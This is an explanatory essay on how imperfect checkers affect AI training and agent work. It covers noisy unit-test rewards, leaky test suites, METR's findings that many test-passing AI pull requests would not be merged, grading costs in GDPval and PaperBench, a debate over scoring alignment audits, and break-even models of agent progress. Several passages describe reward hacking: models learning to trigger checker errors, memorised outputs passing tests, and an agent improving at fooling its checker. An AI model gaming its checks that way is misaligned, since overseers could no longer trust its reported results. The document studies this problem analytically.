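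They also varied the two kinds of error separately, setting each rate to 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% or 50%. Peak unit-test reward fell from 0.892 with both rates at 5% to 0.781 with both at 50%. All 25 combinations used a single random seed, and the scores in between varied irregularly, with the highest, 0.906, at a false-positive rate of 15%.

This table can't show which kind of error is worse. For each problem, the software determined separately whether to reject all the right answers and whether to accept all the wrong ones. If it did either one alone, every attempt got the same score and the model learned nothing from that problem. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal essentially unchanged.

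The 0.781 also looks too high, since J is zero there and the model should not have improved on 0.487. It improved because answers without a properly marked block of code always lost 0.25, regardless of the noise, so the model could still learn to format its answers and finish them within the length limit. Some of the apparent tolerance at lower noise levels may also come from this penalty.

### Test suites with permanent holes

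Real test suites make the same errors each time. If a company's test doesn't catch that a sales program mishandles refunds, the program will pass on every attempt. Such an error can't average out, and it always raises the score of wrong code.

Zhang (2026) measured how errors of this kind affect training in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. One group of models trained on 250 MBPP problems with the original tests, about three per problem, and the other trained on the same problems with about 105 automatically generated tests each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the threshold for a meaningful difference before collecting the data. Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, five times on each set of tests, for 400 steps per run, and repeated the design with two other small models.

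On 292 problems outside the training set, the models trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the weak tests. The upper confidence bound was 0.75 points, well inside the preregistered margin of 1.5. But training improved these models by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 would be more than a third of the gain. The result rules out a large absolute loss, but leaves more uncertainty about how much of the benefit of training was lost by using the weak tests.

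The share of rewarded attempts that failed the stronger tests did not grow either, staying at around 15% throughout training. When two of the models were trained afresh for 800 steps, the share again did not grow, although for one of them a modest rise could easily have gone undetected.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 attempts by the main model that had earned a reward but failed the stronger tests. Of these, 47.6% contained real bugs, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as an error in the stronger test. This part of the study was exploratory, and successive rounds of checking lowered the figure from an initial 69%. For the other two models, the figures were 45% and 63%.

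Most of the false passes were predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 attempts per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. This check takes little compute, and it ranked the problems in nearly the same order as the false passes during training did, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 problems it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would remove about half of the false passes.

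The average hides this because it mixes a few very leaky problems with many sound ones. The equation from *Rate or Fate?* applies to each problem separately. If J is 0.9 on nine problems and zero on a tenth, the average is still 0.81, but the model gets no useful signal on the tenth. If that is the only problem that involves refunds, the model may improve on the other nine and never learn to handle refunds.

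Some results hint at such local damage. The stronger tests gave an advantage of 1.6 points on held-out problems that the check flagged as leaky, compared with 0.03 on the rest. However, five problems accounted for 60% of that advantage, and one of the other models showed the opposite pattern. The average training score was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests, so a team that watched only this score would have preferred the worse tests.

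The models didn't learn to produce more false passes. When a false pass and a genuine one appear in the same group, they get the same boost, so training doesn't favor the false one. In about 12% of the main model's groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, and the whole boost went to wrong code. Even there, the model didn't converge on one particular trick, and on the problem with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, which suggests that the weak tests mostly failed to remove existing errors. These findings come from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems, and larger models or longer training could give different results.

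### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows how often its checker errs, it can adjust the scores. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose replacing each score R, which is 0 or 1, with

corrected score = (R − a)/(1 − a − b)

where a is the false-positive rate and b is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. The denominator is J. With a at 10% and b at 20%, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its corrected score averages 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time and averages 0. Individual scores are still noisy, but their averages are what a perfect checker would give. As J gets close to zero, the division magnifies the noise, and the correction becomes unstable.

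Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction. The correction gives every pass one new value and every fail another, but step 3 of the algorithm turns them back into the original numbers. Cai and colleagues therefore drop the division by the group's standard deviation.

In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in a standard format and 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model solved 20.3% of problems on the first attempt. Training on the uncorrected scores reduced this to 17.6%, while training on scores corrected for the checker's errors raised it to 31.2%.

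The drop to 17.6% is hard to reconcile with the claim that noise only slows learning. J was 0.75 for standard formats and 0.35 for risky ones, so the simple equation predicts improvement for both. The errors depended on how the model wrote its answer, which violates the equation's first assumption, but the experiment doesn't show that this caused the drop.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the error rates. By default, the method subtracts the average corrected score of the other attempts in the group, which cancels the a in the numerator. This leaves only a change in step size and the missing division by the standard deviation. A comparison run that dropped the division without using any error rates would help settle this.

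### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Random scoring errors occur regardless of what the model does, so it can't get more of them by changing its behaviour. Other errors depend on something the model controls, such as how its answer opens, and it can learn during training to trigger them. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that model judges, including GPT-4o, accept 35% to 67% of wrong answers that open by promising to solve the problem step by step.

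Suppose fast versions of the sales program that compute the totals correctly pass the company's test 95% of the time, and occasionally time out because the machine is busy. Versions with ordinary faults pass 5% of the time, and versions that print memorised totals always pass. At the start of training, 50% of attempts are correct, 49% have ordinary faults and 1% print memorised totals. The test therefore accepts about 7% of the wrong programs, which gives a high J of 0.88.

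Training first removes the ordinary faults, so a growing share of the remaining wrong programs are memorised ones. These score 1 on average, while correct programs score 0.95. If training continues long enough, memorised programs come to dominate the model's output. By then nearly all of its wrong programs pass the test, and J has fallen to about −0.05 even though the test is unchanged. J falls because it depends on which wrong answers the model gives as well as on the checker, and training changes those answers.

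One run by Plesner and colleagues looks a little like a model gaming its score. They replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. Qwen3 8B reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. This was a single run, and nobody identified a trick that the model had learned.

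Arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026), which Zhang summarises, give stronger evidence that the pattern of errors matters. Injecting systematic false positives led to results ranging from a mediocre plateau to complete collapse, but random false positives did not have this effect. The damage depended more on the pattern of errors than on their overall rate. The errors in Zhang's own leaky tests fall somewhere between systematic and random. The gaps in the tests were permanent, but the small models made varied mistakes that looked like ordinary errors, and they did not learn to exploit the gaps.

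Random errors and exploitable errors also need different remedies. More training steps can make up for random errors, but they give a model more time to find an error it can exploit. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the correction for known error rates also leaves a bias if the checker's mistakes depend on the style of the answer. Rad and colleagues advise teams to measure J early. An early measurement for the sales program would give 0.88, so the company would need to keep measuring J on the programs the model writes as training goes on.

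## What it costs to check work that needs judgement

To keep measuring J, the company needs verdicts it trusts more than the test's. For many kinds of work, those have to come from people, who are slow and expensive and don't always agree. Greenblatt's claim covers both work that is expensive to check and work that needs judgement to check. These are separate problems, and spending more money helps much more with the first than with the second.

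### Where the cost comes from

If a fast new version of the sales program passes the company's test, the company may still want to know several things about it.

| Question | Why the answer is hard to get | What would make it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Can our engineers maintain it? | An engineer has to read it for an afternoon | More engineers, or a model that predicts their verdict |
| Can it handle every shop's records at once? | A realistic trial takes hundreds of machines for a night | A smaller trial, if small trials predict large ones |
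| Will it get the year-end accounts right? | Nobody knows until January | Old year-end records to run it on |
| Is a clever, compact version better than a plain, slower one? | Good engineers disagree | A decision about whose standard counts |

Some researchers expect AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-check tasks. This seems plausible, because an engineer can get a fairly reliable answer in an afternoon, as can a night of runs on hundreds of machines, and a company can pay for more of either. More money can't shorten the wait for a result that arrives in January, and hiring more engineers doesn't settle a difference of taste.

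The cost of each check still matters, especially in training. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, one pass through a small set of 374 short, easy Python problems, with 16 attempts at each, required 5,984 verdicts. Those would cost about $300 at $0.05 each, or about $1.2 million at $200 each.

Slow feedback is less of an obstacle when the outcomes of similar past work are already known. For example, a company can ask an agent to forecast last year's sales from the data available beforehand, then immediately check the forecast against actual sales, provided those figures weren't in the agent's training data.

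Work that needs judgement can be easier to check than work that doesn't. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, treats verification as easy where human judgement is itself the ground truth, and as hard where the ground truth is out in the world. A model that has read thousands of code reviews can make a decent guess about whether engineers will find a program readable, but somebody has to use the program for a year to learn whether it survives a year of real use. Readability is no longer easier to check if the engineers disagree among themselves, or if the agent learns to write code that looks readable to the model but isn't.

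How hard a task is to check can also depend on who does it. In *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models spanning three years of progress tried to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade. Someone who saw only those attempts might have concluded that the task couldn't be checked.

### How to spend $10,000

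Suppose a test run costs $0.05 and an expert review costs $200. A budget of $10,000 then pays for 200,000 test runs or 50 reviews. Experts could also review only the candidates that score best on the test. Screening 1,000 candidates and reviewing the top 20 costs $50 + $4,000 = $4,050.

The selection formula from earlier gives a rough comparison. The figures below are again illustrative, and assume that the test score correlates with quality at 0.6, experts judge quality perfectly, candidates cost nothing to produce and nobody cheats. The gain is in standard deviations of quality above the average candidate.

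| Method | Cost | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1,000 candidates and keep the top scorer | $50 | 1.9 |
| Have experts read 50 random candidates and keep the best | $10,000 | 2.2 |
| Test 200,000 candidates and keep the top scorer | $10,000 | 2.7 |
| Test 1,000 candidates, have experts read the top 20 and keep the best | $4,050 | 3.0 |

Using the test to make a shortlist and then having experts choose from it produces the best result, for less than half the budget. The shortlist is already about 1.45 standard deviations better than average, and its quality still varies enough that the experts can gain about another 1.5 by choosing from it.

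Experts make mistakes too. If their marks correlated with quality at 0.8, and their errors were unrelated to the test's, the mixture would gain about 2.6. Having them read 50 random candidates would gain only 1.8, slightly less than using the $50 test alone.

Two-stage checking discards a lot of good work. Of the 20 best programs among the 1,000, only about five reach the shortlist, and the best one gets there about 45% of the time. The test screens out the other 15 or so, and the experts never see them. Reading ten random rejects would cost another $2,000 and give the experts only about a 15% chance of finding one of those programs.

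Some of these losses come from tests that reject sound work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict, because their writers meant to check one particular change rather than every correct solution. A test can do even more damage by leaving something out. If it ignores how tangled the code is, and tangled code tends to run faster, all 20 programs on the shortlist may be tangled, and the experts can only choose the least bad.

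Cheating programs are less of a problem when experts check the shortlist than when the company relies on the test alone, as long as they are rare. Suppose that they outscore all honest programs and that experts always recognise them. If 1% of candidates cheat, they fill about half of the 20 places on the shortlist, but the best of the ten honest programs there is still about 2.9 standard deviations above average. If 3% cheat, they usually fill all 20 places, and the company spends $4,000 rejecting them.

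### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

The two METR studies mentioned at the start show how much of real software work tests leave out. In the first, from August 2025, METR gave 18 issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year. Each issue had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent had no access to the tests the developers had written for their fixes, and METR excluded runs in which the agent found the developers' fix online.

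The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed. None was ready to merge into the project's main code. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one still got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission usable, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole job.

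Except for faults in core function, these faults were about as common in the four submissions that passed the tests as in the 11 that failed. Passing was therefore weak evidence of good documentation or formatting, although four submissions are too few to be sure. The reviewers were also not the projects' own maintainers, who might have been more lenient or more strict.

In METR's second study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes that others review before they join the main code. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68% of these. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

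This 68% reflects how much reviewers disagree about finished work. The maintainers thought most of the human fixes were nearly ready to merge, rating them 90% of the way there on average. They disagreed with the original reviewers mainly about final details. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68, so that human work would score 100%.

After this adjustment, the share of AI changes that maintainers would merge was about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing changes. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue.

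METR also estimated each model's time horizon twice, using the same tasks and the same code but a different checker.

| Model | 50% horizon if the tests decide | 50% horizon if maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

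Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about six or seven times as long when measured by the tests as when measured by the maintainers' verdicts. The two measures also rank the models differently. GPT-5 comes second on the tests but ties with the oldest model on the maintainers' verdicts, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The horizons are rough, because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. But the same model came first on both measures, so the test score did carry some information about quality.

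It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The pass rate on the tests rose about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, among only the leading models of their time.

Several features of the study probably made the AI look worse than it would in practice. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a change after a reviewer complains. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. A small check supported this assumption, finding that the tests wrongly rejected a solution for only 1 of 27 issues, but OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct solutions among its hardest problems. However,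 METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current models.

### What graders cost and how often they agree

Work outside software often has no test suite. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compared the work of AI models with that of human professionals on 220 of them. One of these tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average and cost $361 in wages, while judging a model's attempt took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86.

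They then calculated how much review reduces the savings from using AI. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reads the result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. The average cost is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of the review, H is the cost of a human doing the task and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. They counted work as good enough if the expert preferred it to the human's.

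GPT-5 was about 474 times cheaper than people on these tasks, and experts preferred its work 39% of the time. With review and rework included, using it was only 1.18 times cheaper. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, and using it cost more than doing the tasks by hand. When a model costs almost nothing to run, it saves money only if the share of its work that is good enough is greater than the cost of review divided by the cost of doing the task by hand, which is about 24% here. Even a model whose work was always good enough would make these tasks only 4.2 times cheaper if an expert still reviewed everything.

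The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that get through, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing submissions as catastrophic. It also leaves out the review that human work normally gets, so AI looks relatively more expensive. A model stronger than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, would have a higher w, but its work might take just as long to read.

Pairs of experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with experts on 66%. If every comparison has a right answer and graders err independently, each expert is right about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 75%, so the gap in accuracy is wider than the gap in agreement. Their J values would be 0.65 and 0.49. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, but at $258 it would cost more than two-thirds as much as doing the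 task. Some of the disagreement is probably not error, because the graders also considered style and appearance, and extra votes can't improve accuracy on comparisons that have no right answer.

An agent can easily check for some faults that seem to need an expert to spot. GPT-5 had been putting stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting them. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate in comparisons rose by 5 percentage points.

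Research can take far longer to grade. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so the researchers worked with an author of each paper to split the tasks into 8,316 small requirements that a language model could mark as passed or failed. They compared several models with human graders on a sample of attempts.

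| Judge | Agreement with human marks | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | $120 |
| o1-mini | 81% | $72 |
| o3-mini | 83% | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | $830 |

The cheap grading depended on a list of requirements for each paper, and each list took several weeks to write. Wei points out that preparing an answer key or a thorough test suite in advance can make work easy to check. This preparation is worthwhile when there will be many attempts to check, as in training or on a benchmark, but much less so for a research project that somebody will carry out only once.

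Starace and colleagues also tried a cheaper version of the benchmark, in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it to check the results. This cuts the cost of grading to about $10 and removes the need for expensive graphics chips. But for o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. The selection formula suggests that scores on the cheaper version would still be of some use for screening, but a poor basis for a final decision.

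The judges in the table are models from early 2025 or before, and Starace and colleagues expected better judges to follow. A high rate of agreement on ordinary attempts doesn't show how well a judge would grade work designed to fool it, and Starace and colleagues also call for tests of this.

### Reviewers at a company where AI writes most of the code

If reviewers have no time left, a review is a greater burden than its price suggests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set engineers a target of doubling the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year, which made the number of merged pull requests a progress metric for the whole company.

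The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. By comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusting for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold rise to AI use, though they consider the exact size uncertain.

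The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that got a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that got an automated AI review grew from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment.

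The developers don't seem to have reached the target by gaming it. They could easily have split each change into several small pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests overall. These checks don't measure how valuable the extra code was.

Quality did not drop suddenly either. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects and don't capture how easy the code will be to maintain. The number of merged pull requests, which the company had chosen as its measure of success, did not reveal that people were reading less of the code.

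Automated review can fill the gap only if it catches mistakes that the writing model makes. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports an argument by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu that a writer and a checker with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. They also argue that people learn to check work by doing it first, so if AI takes over junior jobs, there may be fewer experts later. This comes from an economic model, and the company's figures don't test it.

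### A dispute over building a score

Some fields have no accepted score, and researchers disagree about whether to build one. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed a score for alignment auditing, which means investigating an AI model for problems such as hidden goals or a habit of flattering users. Researchers train a model to have a known problem, then have an AI agent look for it. A new auditing tool counts as progress if it helps agents find the problem more often.

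Marks argued that alignment researchers often can't tell whether their work is succeeding. Researchers who design model architectures have an imperfect number to improve, but they broadly agree that raising it means progress. Without such a number, he argued, a few prominent people decide what seems important, and newcomers don't know what to work on.

The score takes months of work to build. Marks estimated that the first good test model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work for one person, although he thought he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. For open-ended audits, his team had only one test of this quality, so they had to use it both to tune and to evaluate their agents. He warned that this overlap makes it easy to steer the agents towards the answer by accident, since the hard part of an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis.

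Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He argued that great scientific advances bring new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones. If physicists after Galileo had chosen a number and tried to raise it, he said, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they couldn't have known which numbers mattered. He thought newcomers to a confusing field are right to be unsure what to do, and that the main skill they need to learn is judging the quality of research.

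Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none. He said he was defending one particular metric, which he had reached after much thought and several technical advances, and not telling everyone to invent their own. He also argued that Ngo's objection applies to any concrete problem researchers set in advance, with or without a number attached. He thought that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. His example was the atomic physicists of 1945, whose bomb was convincing evidence for their theories. Ngo replied that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve.

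Part of this dispute is testable. Marks suggested testing auditing agents on released models with publicly known faults, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. If the tools that work best on planted problems also work best on these, scores on planted problems probably indicate how well a tool finds real ones. But such a test can include only faults that somebody has found. A model that hid its aims from every auditor would never get into the test set, so a tool could score perfectly and still miss every model of that kind.

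## How a small gain in capability can produce a large gain in results

A company that has settled for a flawed score can leave an agent working to raise it for days. Whether the result is useful may depend on a small difference in the agent's capability. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how this can happen.

### Progress per step

The agent proposes one change to the sales program after another. A share p of its changes are improvements, and each adds 1 to the program's true quality. The rest are setbacks, and each takes 1 away. The checker accepts improvements at rate t and setbacks at rate f, and every accepted change stays in the program. On average, each proposal adds

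pt − (1 − p)f

Compare two checkers that both accept 80% of improvements. The weak one also accepts 30% of setbacks, the strong one only 2%.

| Share of changes that are improvements | Progress per proposal, weak checker | Progress per proposal, strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.025 | 0.185 |
| 30% | 0.030 | 0.226 |
| 35% | 0.085 | 0.267 |

With the weak checker, the first agent slowly ruins the program, the second slowly improves it, and the third improves it almost three times as fast as the second. With the strong checker, going from 30% to 35% speeds up progress by only about 18%.

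The same formula can be written as

(t + f)(p − b), where b = f/(t + f)

and b is the break-even share, at which improvements and setbacks cancel out. It is about 27% for the weak checker and 2.4% for the strong one. An agent just above break-even makes so little progress that a small rise in p multiplies it. With the strong checker, almost any agent worth running is already far above break-even, so the same rise matters much less.

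A weak checker is still undesirable because progress is slower with it in every row. The third agent needs about 1,200 proposals to gain 100 points, compared with about 375 under the strong checker. The extra five percentage points raise progress per proposal by 0.055 under the weak checker and 0.041 under the strong one, a modest difference. The proportional gain under the weak checker is large mainly because progress was so slow to begin with.

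The weak checker's Youden's index is 0.5 in every row, including the one where the program gets worse. Of the first agent's 1,000 proposals, 250 are improvements and 750 are setbacks. The checker accepts 200 of the improvements and 225 of the setbacks. This raises the share of improvements from 25% of proposals to 47% of accepted changes, but setbacks are still the majority. A positive index is enough in the training method described earlier because the algorithm only compares attempts with each other. Here the program keeps every accepted change, so it gets better only if accepted improvements outnumber accepted setbacks.

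Break-even also limits how far the work can go. Real agents use up the easy improvements, so p tends to fall as the program gets better, and progress stops when p reaches b. If p falls in proportion to the quality gained, an agent that starts at 35% gets 2.8 times as far as one that starts at 30% with the weak checker, and 1.18 times as far with the strong checker.

Expensive checking also creates a break-even point, even if the checker never makes a mistake. Suppose an expert charges $200 to review a proposed change, and an improvement is worth $1,000. If each proposal has probability p of being an improvement, it earns 1,000p − 200 dollars on average, which is $0 at 20%, $20 at 22% and $50 at 25%. The professional tasks in *GDPval* had a threshold of this kind at about 24%. The model therefore covers both difficulties in Greenblatt's claim, expensive checks and unreliable ones.

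A capability gain would probably change more than p. If p rises from 30% to 35% and the agent also gets better at catching its own bad changes before submitting them, so that f falls from 0.30 to 0.25, progress rises from 0.03 to about 0.12. But if the agent instead gets better at fooling the checker, so that f rises to 0.40, progress falls to 0.02 despite the same rise in p.

In the model, a setback is exactly as large as an improvement, but a mistake in a company's accounts could easily outweigh the benefit of a faster run. If a setback does twice as much harm as an improvement does good, the break-even point with the weak checker rises to 43%, and all three agents in the table make the program worse.

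A short trial also won't reliably show which side of break-even an agent is on. After 100 proposals with the weak checker, the agent that ruins the program in the long run has, by luck, improved it in about 3 trials out of 10. The agent at 30% has made it worse about as often. Greenblatt doesn't estimate p, t or f for the tasks he has in mind, so the model shows that a small gain in capability can have a large effect, but not that today's agents are close to break-even on those tasks.

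### Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine of every ten mistakes, it will finish with no uncorrected mistakes 90% of the time. An observer who scored single steps would see accuracy rise only from 99% to 99.9% and might consider the gain minor.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out how the length of task that a model can complete depends on its accuracy per step. If every step succeeds with probability q and any mistake is fatal, the length at which the model succeeds half the time is

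H = ln(0.5)/ln(q)

If a task requires every step to be right and errors are independent, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. At high accuracy, halving the error rate doubles this length, so each doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. Going from 64 steps to 128 takes about half a percentage point, and going from 128 to 256 takes about a quarter of a point.

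They then tested models on a task with almost nothing to figure out. Each model got a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs before turn 15. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although both had been near-perfect on the first turn.

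Accuracy also got worse as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. With a perfect record, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reason before answering did not, and they could also do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, failed at four. For models whose earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, catching a mistake early has the second benefit of keeping later steps more accurate.

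But the formula for H describes most real work poorly. It assumes that every hour of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, so longer jobs should fail more often. They apparently don't on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. METR's note on time horizons reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and says the reason is unclear.

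There is other evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *On economics of A(S)I agents* describes this risk with a shape parameter, which is 1 when the risk stays constant and lower when it declines. Citing an analysis by Hamilton, it gives 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, a worker would succeed 0.1% of the time with a parameter of 1, about 3% with 0.7, and about 20% with 0.37. Recovery from mistakes would produce this pattern, and so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because an agent that is still doing fine after several hours is probably on an easy one. Greenblatt says in a footnote to his Redwood Research post that a 50% horizon mostly reflects differences between tasks, more than random failure on any one task.

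### Horizons that grow faster than exponentially

Greenblatt uses error recovery to argue that time horizons on ESNI tasks, which are easy to check and need no new ideas, are now growing faster than exponentially. A system that can keep noticing and repairing its mistakes can work indefinitely, so its time horizon has no limit. If some finite level of capability is enough for that, doublings of the time horizon must eventually require smaller capability gains. He thinks the required level is lower for ESNI tasks because mistakes are easier to spot.

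Suppose an agent introduces ten faults a day. If it can repair only nine a day, it will have 100 unrepaired faults after 100 days. If it can repair eleven, the backlog stays small no matter how long the project lasts. This is another break-even point, and once an agent crosses it, the buildup of faults in principle no longer limits how long a project it can handle.

Extra time can even make a task easier. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* gives the example of a chess grandmaster who loses a game of bullet chess, where each player has very little time, but would have won at a slower pace because there is more room to recover from errors.

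A comment on METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reaches the same conclusion by a different route. The commenter imagines an AI that reliably does tasks that take a professional ten years but cannot do tasks that take 160 years. The gap is four doublings, and the commenter finds it implausible that closing it would take another two years. The commenter suggests that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first took seven months, infinitely many doublings would be complete within 70 months. With a 5% reduction, the total would be 140 months. The date therefore depends heavily on the size of the reduction, which nobody has measured well.

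Greenblatt's evidence is mostly his own experience with large projects. He forecast that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on reasonably difficult ESNI tasks would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. So even on these tasks, he expects many projects to fail because of problems the agent can't fix.

The argument is weaker for tasks with flawed metrics, because an agent can only repair mistakes it notices. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and its tests miss one mistake in ten. Even if it repairs the rest instantly, it has only an even chance of completing 693 steps without leaving a permanent fault. Getting better at repairs won't increase that number. The agent has to make fewer mistakes or find a way to detect the ones its tests miss. If the company can tolerate a few permanent faults, the limit is further off but still exists. Faster-than-exponential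 growth on ES tasks is therefore not much reason to expect the same on work where the checker can never detect some kinds of mistakes.

### A million steps without an error

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but almost never with more.

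Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. Each call to the model covers a single move. The model sees the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position.
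2. Several calls answer the same question, and MAKER takes the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other.
3. MAKER throws out any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because a rambling or garbled answer often means that the model has got confused.

Suppose each answer is right with probability q and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

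1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)ᵏ)

For q = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The formulas also give the lead needed for a 95% chance of making every move correctly, and roughly how many calls that takes.

| Accuracy of a single answer | Lead needed | Calls per move |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 421 votes | 21,000 |
| 52% | 211 votes | 5,300 |
| 60% | 42 votes | 210 |
| 90% | 8 votes | 10 |
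| 99% | 4 votes | 4 |
| 99.9% | 3 votes | 3 |

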